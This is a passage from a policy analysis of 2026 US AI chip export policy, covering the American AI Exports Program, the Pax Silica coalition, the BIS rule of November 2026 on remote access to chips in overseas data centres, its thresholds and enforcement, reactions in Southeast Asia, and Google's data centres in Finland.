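A rich country in the Diffusion Rule's quota group, on the other hand, might have preferred the draft, which replaced the fixed quota with a way to get more chips in return for investment. The UAE had already made investment pledges that would presumably have met the condition. This comparison applies only to the draft that Reuters saw, because officials might still have exempted allies before publishing the rule.

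On 16 March, three days after the withdrawal of the draft rule, the Commerce Department announced the call for export packages in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the programme and the draft rule as separate initiatives that ran in parallel. The dates support that reading, because the department had been consulting companies about the programme since October.

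Bilateral deals continued to link chips to investment. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centres that US companies operate there. The department presented the deal as a follow-up to Qatar's 2025 economic partnership with the United States, which is worth at least $1.2 trillion and includes direct investment in the United States. It also announced requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, but gave no details.

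### Pax Silica

The State Department has been building a coalition to go with the exports. Pax Silica, which it announced in December 2025, is meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg leads it. The founding declaration calls for members to invest jointly, protect sensitive technologies and reduce "coercive" dependence on others, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026).

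The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, from a Washington think tank, counts eleven countries as the first signatories. By June 2026 the coalition had 21 members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026):

- in Europe: Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the EU itself
- in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
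- in the Middle East: Israel, Qatar and the UAE
- in the Americas: Argentina, Costa Rica and the United States

Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not on the list of Pax Silica members. The Atlantic Council thinks Washington chose members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea manufacture chips, Australia has minerals, and at least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds. The think tank also considers Pax Silica more transactional than the Biden administration's policies and less concerned with restricting access to the most advanced AI.

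Helberg has promised members practical benefits. In June he announced the Pax Pass, which is meant to use pre-approved processing and cargo checks to speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama. At the same event 35 countries, more than belong to the coalition, signed a declaration on AI opportunity.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. More than half of the June members did not sign, including every EU country and the EU itself. One of them was the Netherlands, which had coordinated its controls on chipmaking equipment with the United States.

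The signatories agreed on what they need to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are those whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and five are proposed:

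- policy that favours innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience of AI

The declaration imposes no obligations and contains no deadlines, budgets or penalties. It is worded as a statement of principles, in which the signatories "affirm", "declare" and are "resolved". They reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each country with its own laws. They also did not have to agree on terms, since "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some of them, according to a footnote.

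Signing also does not bring easier access to chips. The next day BIS released its rule on remote access, which put Singapore, a signatory, under a licence requirement. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also prevents designers of advanced chips headquartered in Israel from qualifying as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS warned that it might impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, or lower their status in the US export control system. A signatory that fails to stop diversion therefore risks much more under US regulations than under the declaration.

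The declaration does not mention China, but its references to "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices" repeat familiar American complaints about Beijing. China's government has objected for years that Washington stretches national security to hold back Chinese companies and disrupts global supply chains. It could make the same objection to Pax Silica, which aims to build supply chains among countries that Washington trusts. The objection is overstated for the declaration itself, because signatories remain free to trade with China. It applies more strongly to the exports programme, which bans Chinese companies, and to US chip controls.

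### Does a full package create lasting influence?

The case for selling the whole stack rests partly on timing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants American chips to be "already there and already around the world" by the time China can export its own, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Launches AI Export Drive to Globalize US Tech Stack*. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* also predicts that US usage and development standards will spread abroad with the technology and "determine the values and victors of the future".

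How long such influence lasts depends on what a buyer can replace, and models are the easiest part to replace. A ministry that uses an American model through a standard interface can send the same requests to another model, and Salesforce already lets customers use models from several companies. A buyer that owns its chips can also run a Chinese open-weight model on them. American hardware therefore does not guarantee that people will use American models, let alone adopt American standards.

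Data systems and applications are harder to replace. Over time an organisation adapts its records, staff training and daily routines to them, and moving to another supplier can cost more than the software did. This is the best argument for selling a complete package, especially to governments with few engineers of their own, which might never switch even if each part had a substitute.

Chips are expensive, and software written for one maker's chips often needs work before it runs well on another's. This is the strongest part of Kratsios's argument, but it holds only until the chips become outdated and the buyer has to choose a supplier again. By then, Chinese companies may have more to offer. According to the Hindustan Times, Huawei and other Chinese companies have already expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America.

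Whoever keeps the chips also remains subject to US law. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, even chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This obligation comes with the chips, so the buyer cannot escape it by changing its models or applications, and Washington would have the same hold over a customer that had bought only chips. The rest of the package adds influence mainly through data systems and applications, and only while the buyer finds it too costly to switch.

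That legal hold also gives buyers a reason to look for alternatives. According to a summary on the website Just Security, Washington's move away from a rules-based export regime is leading India to hedge against heavy reliance on American technology. India has this concern even though it is a member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Buyers also have to consider that Washington can restrict models as well as chips. An analysis on the same site calls a US order on Anthropic's models "unprecedented" in its breadth.

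Other buyers may not need what the consortia want to sell. IFP points to Kenya, where a 1-gigawatt data centre planned by Microsoft and G42 has reportedly stalled. IFP advised the Commerce Department to look for evidence of lasting demand before approving packages, and to encourage companies to offer smaller ones. The department has partly followed this advice by letting buyers choose individual layers. But evidence of buyer interest was optional in the applications for the first 33 packages, so some of them may be on offer even though no buyer has asked for them.

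## Controlling rented computing power: the US rule of November 2026

The more American chips foreign data centres hold, the more there are for Chinese companies to rent. Since October 2023, sellers had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for a data centre in Malaysia. Renting the same chips needed no licence, because BIS had long advised that the "service of providing computational capacity" was outside its rules (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

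BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is American.

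Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale sees the arrangement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to act.

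### What is known about renting and smuggling

Nobody publishes a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but trade figures give a hint. As BIS tightened exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the most advanced US chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The figures don't show whether the chips served local, American or Chinese customers, or were re-exported. The article suggests that some were probably smuggled, but that there was little reason to take that risk while renting appeared to be legal.

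There is better evidence that renting mattered to leading Chinese developers. In the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. The US does not allow sales of that generation of chips to China. Fedasiuk thinks Chinese laboratories have used overseas data centres "to great effect" for years.

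The amounts may be large. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. If all of that powered AI equipment as efficient as the machines at Stargate Abilene, which need about 809 watts per H100e, it would come to

628,000,000 ÷ 809 ≈ 776,000 H100e

The assumption is generous and the lease was a forecast, but even half the result would exceed the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, which is 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

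In the best-known investigation, US agencies are examining whether Megaspeed International diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from Southeast Asian data centres. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Epoch AI's cost figures for Abilene imply roughly $21,000 per H100e for servers and networking, so the purchases might amount to 230,000 H100e, or fewer if the chips were older.

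The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list a month later. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia are also examining whether servers or chips routed through Malaysia went on to destinations other than those the shippers had declared.

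Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says he has seen no documents showing that data centre tenants re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. His government is checking customs records and wants to see shipping manifests before it accuses anyone. The lack of documents is weak evidence either way, because Malaysia had not required data centres to disclose their chips or customers.

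### When a data centre needs a licence

BIS first regulates whoever supplies the chips. For example, a distributor in Taiwan needs a US licence to supply servers to a data centre in Thailand if the distributor has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. No licence exception applies, and the requirement also covers data centres in Germany or Japan.

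Assembling the servers abroad does not exempt them from the rule. US export rules normally let a foreign manufacturer ignore a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers cannot use this allowance if they know, at any point in the supply chain, that a data centre will use the product in the prohibited way.

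BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial for most direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese company therefore now has a better chance of lawfully renting a GB300 server in Thailand than of buying one.

The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported, as National Law Review points out. The rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas. American investigators can at least reach the operator directly there, but the gap fits badly with BIS's warnings about weapons and cyberattacks, since those risks do not depend on where the chips are.

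### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips have higher ratings, so fewer of them reach the threshold. By National Law Review's approximate figures, a B300, the chip now filling Abilene, has a TPP of 54,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222

The 223rd chip takes the data centre over the limit.

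| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These ratings overstate the performance of newer chips. Epoch AI counts each B300 as about 2.5 H100s for 8-bit work, so 223 B300s equal only about 560 H100s. At Abilene's efficiency, those B300s would need about 450 kilowatts. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, more than twenty times as much.

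A cluster of this size is too small to train a frontier model in any useful time. At their peak rate on 8-bit numbers, 758 H100s perform

758 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take

10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 67 million seconds, or about 2.1 years

At a more realistic third of peak speed, it would take more than six years. With 223 B300s, it would take eight to nine years. A run the size of GPT-4's, about 10²⁵ operations, would still take the H100s seven to eight months.

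BIS set the limit so low because it wanted to control running advanced models as well as training them, and a few racks can handle many requests. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. To finish 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at a third of peak speed, a laboratory would need about 19,500 H100s, or 26 clusters just under the threshold. If it connected the clusters for one training run, they would probably count as a single data centre.

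The drawback is that BIS will have to examine many rentals far smaller than the ones it was worried about. The limit is less than half of what one buyer could have received each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. It is also fixed, so with each new generation, fewer chips will be enough to reach it.

### Whose use counts

BIS adds up compute across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The link may be purely digital. An operator that rents a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three linked sites provides 14.2 million TPP and needs a licence, even though each site is well below the limit.

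Many cloud regions are designed to work this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether operators must count unrelated customers' use together. If they must, a provider with forty small Chinese clients could need a licence even though none rents more than twenty chips. The firm advises operators to document the method they choose.

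According to the preamble, the requirement also covers renting through an intermediary. It applies if a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a company from China or another D:5 country, takes part in such training or provides models to that company. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Jakarta and sells access to its model to a retailer in Shenzhen. On a literal reading, the data centre may need a licence, although the retailer has no direct access to the chips and may use very little of their capacity. BIS has not explained how to divide the compute among the start-up's customers.

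A data centre may also need new authorisation after its chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which needs its own authorisation even if the chips stay in the same racks. Whoever possesses the hardware is responsible, including an owner who bought the building years later. Suppliers that ship without a licence must therefore tell the recipient in writing that later changes may need authorisation, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

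BIS expects suppliers to learn about these customers by collecting the data centre's customer checks. The checks must be able to show whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS added the question about control so that companies could not avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

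The presumption means operators gain nothing by not asking who uses the computing power, but it also catches honest operators who do not know. A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling to customers that bring their own machines, and it may know little about who ultimately uses them, as Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Most Malaysian operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Katten recommends new contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit, suspend or drop a customer.

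### Recommendations and the February deadline

BIS exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, video, software or anything else new does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The supplier must report to BIS the customer, the amount of compute and its own checks.

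The exemption for recommendation systems matters to a company such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on choosing what to show people. It could presumably rent chips abroad to rank videos, but not to run a chatbot. BIS reasonably considers recommendation less dangerous, but a renter can switch the same chips from one use to the other by changing the software. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to keep track of what its customer runs.

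Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and warns that BIS must have granted the licence by then, not just received the application. Otherwise the data centre will "face future export restrictions". BIS has not defined the "significant volume" of compute that triggers this duty, though it seems to mean the same 12 million TPP. The preamble and the regulation also appear to conflict on recommender systems. According to Katten, the preamble gives operators that serve these systems only 90 days before they need a licence, but the exemption in the regulation has no end date.

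The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until mid-January. BIS would then have about a month to correct any of this before the deadline.

### Five countries and an American exemption

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to chips going to those countries, regardless of who will use them. A Malaysian university buying servers for cancer research needs a licence just as a cloud company does. BIS reviews each application individually, considering the country's export controls and how well it cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

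Fedasiuk calls the four Southeast Asian countries major hubs for chips bound for China or rented to Chinese laboratories. He calls Brazil "the outlier", says he does not follow it closely, and guesses that its computing industry and loose rules on disclosing who runs a business drew attention. Before the rule was published, The Information reported that Norway and South Africa would be on the list, but neither was in the final text.

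BIS also made it harder for chip designers in the five countries to show that their products fall outside its controls. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), factories can no longer use a chip's transistor count to clear it if the designer is located in, or owned from, the five countries or several groups that BIS already restricts. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad.

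A supplier does not need the country licence if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Instead, the supplier, not the American cloud company, must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the chips' destination, the products and quantities sent, their total processing performance and the date of each shipment.

| | Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia | US cloud company in Malaysia | Any company's data centre in the United States |
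|---|---|---|---|
| Receives advanced chips | supplier needs a licence | no licence, monthly reports | no export licence |
| Rents them to a Malaysian bank | no further licence | no further licence | no licence |
| Provides over 12 million TPP to a Chinese company | licence | licence | outside the new control |

The two companies in Malaysia could compete for the same customers. The American one can order chips as soon as it has a customer. The local one cannot promise a delivery date until BIS has decided on its application, and in the meantime it has to pay for land, power contracts and perhaps a finished building. A lender would probably charge the Malaysian company more for a loan, even if BIS approved every application in the end.

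American companies have no such advantage in serving Chinese customers. WilmerHale notes that the data centre control has no exception for US-headquartered operators. The Information had reported that BIS would exempt American-run data centres that blocked users from embargoed countries, but a data centre that blocks those users would not need an exemption from this control.

There is a reasonable case for treating American buyers differently, because US investigators can inspect their records and prosecute their managers at home, and BIS can check the monthly reports against those records. These are reasons to trust a company's oversight, but BIS grants the exemption based on where the company is headquartered. A new American company with hardly any compliance staff qualifies immediately, while a Singapore bank with strict customer checks gets credit for them only when it applies for a licence.

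Local companies may respond by leasing their data centres to American companies. Johari expects easier checks where the final customers are American companies, and the exemption covers chips whose end user is headquartered in the United States. If BIS treats the renter of a whole campus as the end user, a Malaysian owner could get chips without a licence by leasing the entire campus to Microsoft or Google, but not by serving Malaysian businesses.

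### Is the Emirati requirement new?

The law firms disagree about the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight lists it under the new licence requirements, with an exception for approved companies. Greenberg Traurig attributes the UAE's treatment to the earlier rule that favoured it.

Greenberg Traurig is right on the substance. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* confirms that the July rule had already kept the Emirati licence requirement. BIS carried that requirement over in November when it rewrote the surrounding paragraphs and removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, so G42's access to chips is no narrower than before. The data centre control is new for the UAE and applies there as it does everywhere else outside the United States.

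### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale says the November rule appears to expand them, from controlling the export of chips to controlling what non-American companies do for their customers. According to Fedasiuk, the Commerce Department considered regulating computing power as early as the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority.

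The Remote Access Security Act was meant to provide that authority. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, arguing that controls on physical exports still let China reach American technology through the cloud. The House passed it, but the Senate has not, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Korea Times reports that senators are also considering bills on licence reviews, chip tracking and aligning allies' restrictions with American ones.

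BIS had urged Congress to pass Lawler's bill, so a company challenging the rule would ask why BIS needed a law for a power it now says it already had. BIS could answer that agencies often seek laws to confirm a disputed power, but it would also have to explain its advice of 2009 and 2014.

The objection is weaker for new sales, because the seller is shipping a product and export controls often require a licence based on what the buyer will do with it. It is stronger for chips already abroad. When a data centre in Johor signs a new Chinese customer, no hardware moves, and the operator may never have dealt with an American company. BIS's position depends on treating the new customer as a change in the chips' end use and therefore as a transfer. A court that regarded the rental as only a service would probably reject that position.

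WilmerHale finds the legal basis for the 90-day deadline even less clear, because BIS does not identify the prohibition that the required licence would lift. Companies may hesitate to challenge the rule in court because many depend on BIS for other licences. If the next Congress passed a similar bill, it could settle the legal question for future rentals.

### Were earlier rentals already unlawful?

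In the preamble BIS also claims that some past rentals broke a rule it issued in October 2023. Under that rule sellers need a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads the phrase to cover a Chinese company that bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's total compute. It says the control was never limited to chips delivered to Chinese companies, and it invites violators to report themselves.

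The two controls can give different results for the same data centre.

| Data centre | H100s rented by one Chinese company | Control of 2023, as BIS now reads it | Control of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 (60%) | licence | licence |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 (40%) | no licence | licence |
| 600 H100s | 600 (100%) | licence | no licence |

In the last case the data centre is under the 12 million TPP threshold, but the older control, as BIS describes it, has no minimum size. An operator that checks only the new threshold could miss the older control.

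Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "contestable", but they have some merit. If a company builds a data centre for one Chinese tenant and orders exactly the chips the tenant asks for, it is reasonable to say that the chips are for the tenant. The old advice concerned the service of providing capacity, so it did not necessarily settle whether a seller could supply the hardware.

But BIS had not given companies this test. According to National Law Review, the 2023 rule did not expressly mention chips whose computing power reached China as a service. When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such services. An operator with one large Chinese tenant had good reason to think it was acting lawfully. BIS might find it easier to penalise an operator that knew its tenant was dictating purchases, or that hid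 the tenant's identity, than one that had relied on published advice.

Self-disclosure is therefore risky. It may earn a company leniency, but it also gives BIS the facts for a case that the company might otherwise have won. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before disclosing.

### Who will check?

"It is all going to come down to enforcement," says Fedasiuk. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises similar doubts about BIS's capacity and the cost of compliance. Commerce officials had already faced criticism for inaction over Megaspeed, according to a New York Post report cited by The Tech Portal. The Megaspeed investigation began two years before the rule and concerned one company that had made very large purchases. Under the new rule, BIS must also identify much smaller rentals, in any country, by customers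 who may appear only in a reseller's files.

The United States has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to detect diversion. A tracker can show that a server has left Malaysia, but not that someone in Hangzhou is logged in to a server that is still in Malaysia. To detect such remote use, BIS depends on the data centre's customer records, informants and cooperation from the host government.

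Malaysia does not yet have those records. According to The Straits Times, Johari told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that operators had not yet given his ministry details of their customers in China. He plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips subject to US export controls they import. The government expects to bring its data centre bill to parliament in 2027, and the US deadline for existing customers is in February. Tan, the MBSB analyst, wants a confidential reporting system first, so that the authorities can find the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

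Suppliers will therefore do most of the checking in the early months. They have a strong reason to be careful, because BIS assumes the worst if a data centre will not answer. But they also have a reason to accept paperwork that looks in order, because every rejected customer is a lost sale. BIS can refuse later shipments to an operator that lied, which matters most to operators that plan to keep buying American chips.

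If National Law Review is right that legal renting gave Chinese companies less reason to divert chips, closing the rental route could also send some of that demand back to smugglers. The licence requirement for the five countries is partly a defence against this, but smugglers may use other routes. BIS's threat to penalise countries that tolerate evasion gives governments some reason to watch for this.

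### Malaysia, Singapore and industry respond

Malaysia has chosen to comply. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," Johari told reporters. He wants more detail from Washington about licences and services for third parties, and will inform all 117 approved data centre projects once he has it. He also thinks the United States should check buyers itself and tell Malaysia who intends to bring in chips. Malaysia tightened its own rules on exporting and transshipping American AI chips in July 2026.

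Data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the RM350.4 billion of investment that Malaysia's government approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Malaysian bank CIMB considers the country the most exposed in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction would lower economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. That is small compared with the 4.8 to 5.3% growth that the government forecasts for 2026, partly because foreign cloud companies import much of their equipment. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says that Western companies dominate the largest data centres and use them mainly for their own needs, which would leave much of the industry within the American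 exemption.

The US has also blacklisted several companies in the region, including three it called Malaysian. Malaysia says only two of them are Malaysian, but has promised to tell data centre operators not to house or serve any of the three.

Singapore has said less about the rule, and was "studying the details" on the day of its release, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Garekar thinks the crackdown could end the region's data centre boom. That seems unlikely if most of the growth comes from American cloud companies, but smaller local operators with Chinese tenants could lose both their customers and their chip supply.

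Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before BIS issued a rule. BIS gave no permanent protection to existing contracts, so those reservations secured at most three months of access unless BIS grants licences.

Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Nvidia has a clear commercial interest, since it profits from selling chips that are then rented to Chinese companies. Its argument is stronger for small rentals, where the United States gives up sales and goodwill to prevent uses that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business. The argument is much weaker for a company that wants to rent twenty thousand chips for a training run, because few Chinese suppliers could offer anything comparable. BIS could partly address Nvidia's objection by raising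 the threshold, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on that and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

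## Building abroad or at home

BIS's rule of November 2026 limits who may use American chips in other countries. On 20 November, the day after it took effect, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on any US company that builds data centres abroad. His one example was a project in Finland, where Google plans to spend at least €13 billion in two years. Sellers do not normally need a licence to send chips to Finland, a NATO ally, so Google's plan shows why a company builds abroad when export controls hardly affect the decision.

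### Why Google chose Finland

On 9 September 2026, Google (2026) announced new data centres at Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala, in the northern half of Finland, and more capacity at its existing site in Hamina, on the south coast. It will spend the equivalent of $15.1 billion on them in 2027 and 2028, according to Lehto in *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure and buy nuclear power*, who also reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, is investing $195 to 205 billion worldwide in 2026. If Alphabet's budget stayed that size, Finland would receive a little under 4% of it each year.

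Google's announcement gives no figure for computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment allows a guess:

15.1 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.4 gigawatts

At Abilene's power use per H100e, that would be about 490,000 H100e, a tenth of what Google owned at the end of 2025. The true number could be much lower, because some of the money will go to ordinary servers and grid equipment, or much higher, because Google's own chips probably cost it less than Nvidia's would.

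Developers look first for electricity they can get soon, because chips lose value while they sit without power. Northern Finland generates more electricity than it uses and already has strong power lines. Google picked the sites with the grid operator, Fingrid, and the state agency Business Finland. *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* (Frances and Vens, 2026) cites a Google-commissioned study that estimates that putting a hypothetical gigawatt of new demand in the north instead of the south would save Finnish consumers €520 million over 20 years. That is less than €5 a year for each Finn, so Google probably benefits more, because it does not have to wait for new lines.

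The price of power also has to be predictable. Google signed a 22-year contract with the utility Fortum for power from Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. It starts in 2028 and covers half of the plant's capacity from 2030 to 2049, according to World Nuclear News' *Google signs up for electricity from Finnish nuclear power plant*. Loviisa supplies about 10% of Finland's electricity, so Google has reserved about 5% of the country's supply. Google's president, Ruth Porat, calls this "bring your own power". That overstates the deal, since the plant already runs, but Fortum says a long contract gives it the certainty to pay for extending the plant's life beyond 2030. Finland's cold climate also lowers the electricity bill, because cooling takes less power.

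Some companies also build abroad because someone else will pay. Gulf state funds finance buildings and chips, which attracts developers that cannot afford their own. Google, by contrast, did not need a local backer to build in Finland.

Distance to users matters too, though less than companies sometimes imply. "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey," Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on CBS, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*. He compared it to lighting Helsinki from a New Jersey power plant. Data crosses an ocean much more easily than electricity does. Light travels through fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second and the two places are about 6,600 kilometres apart, so a request and its answer need at least

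2 × 6,600 ÷ 200,000 = 0.066 seconds

Real cables take detours, which brings the delay to perhaps a tenth of a second. That would annoy someone playing a fast video game, and it adds up in business software that exchanges many messages with a server. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the extra delay.

Laws on where companies may process data are a firmer reason to build abroad. Ina Fried of Axios notes that companies need foreign sites to comply with such laws and to keep services reliable (comment accompanying Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). A hospital that has to keep patient records in the EU cannot use a server in Virginia, even if the connection is fast.

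### Opposition at home and in Finland

About three quarters of American voters in the November midterms opposed a new data centre in their community, according to an Associated Press poll in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Bragg reports that voters favoured limits in 52 of the 53 local and state ballot measures on data centres up to November 2026.

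Finns have been less vocal, but Google met opposition in Finland too. Lehto reports in *Finland risks strained power supply after Google AI deal, opposition warns* that the day after Google's announcement, opposition parties demanded a national permit system to prevent power shortages and price rises. By then Google's subsidiary Tuike Finland had been clearing land for months. A nature conservation group said the company had felled more than 300 hectares of forest at Muhos before the environmental impact assessment was finished.

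On 6 October the Finnish supervisory agency told Tuike to stop felling, digging and road building at Muhos and Kajaani until the assessments were complete, according to Helsinki Times' *Google ordered to halt data centre works in Finland over environmental concerns*. Google agreed, saying it had acted in good faith under forestry law but had not met its own standards. Police are investigating possible water-law offences and environmental damage at Muhos and expect the investigation to continue into 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande*. More than 96,000 people have signed an initiative for a special levy on data centres and closer supervision of them, according to UA.News' *Finland’s regulator halts Google’s preparatory work for data centers*.

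Finland's spare power could run out as well. ChannelNews reports that data centres have signed agreements for 5 gigawatts of grid connections, more than the 4.4 gigawatts of Finland's five reactors combined. Fingrid estimates that Finland would have to produce 40% more electricity by 2030 if every project went ahead. Developers often reserve connections they never use, so the real increase will probably be smaller.

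### Training and everyday use

Smith wants policymakers to treat the training of the most advanced models separately from ordinary cloud services. The two have different site requirements.

| | Training a frontier model | Running models for users |
|---|---|---|
| Power | hundreds of megawatts, preferably on one campus | the same total can be spread over many sites |
| Distance to users | irrelevant | matters for games, voice and business software |
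| Data-location laws | matter only if the training data fall under them | often decide the country |
| Interruptions | the developer resumes from a saved copy | users notice at once |

A developer could therefore train a model in Texas and serve European users from Finland. Google says its Finnish sites will run Gemini, Search, Maps and YouTube, which fits that pattern.

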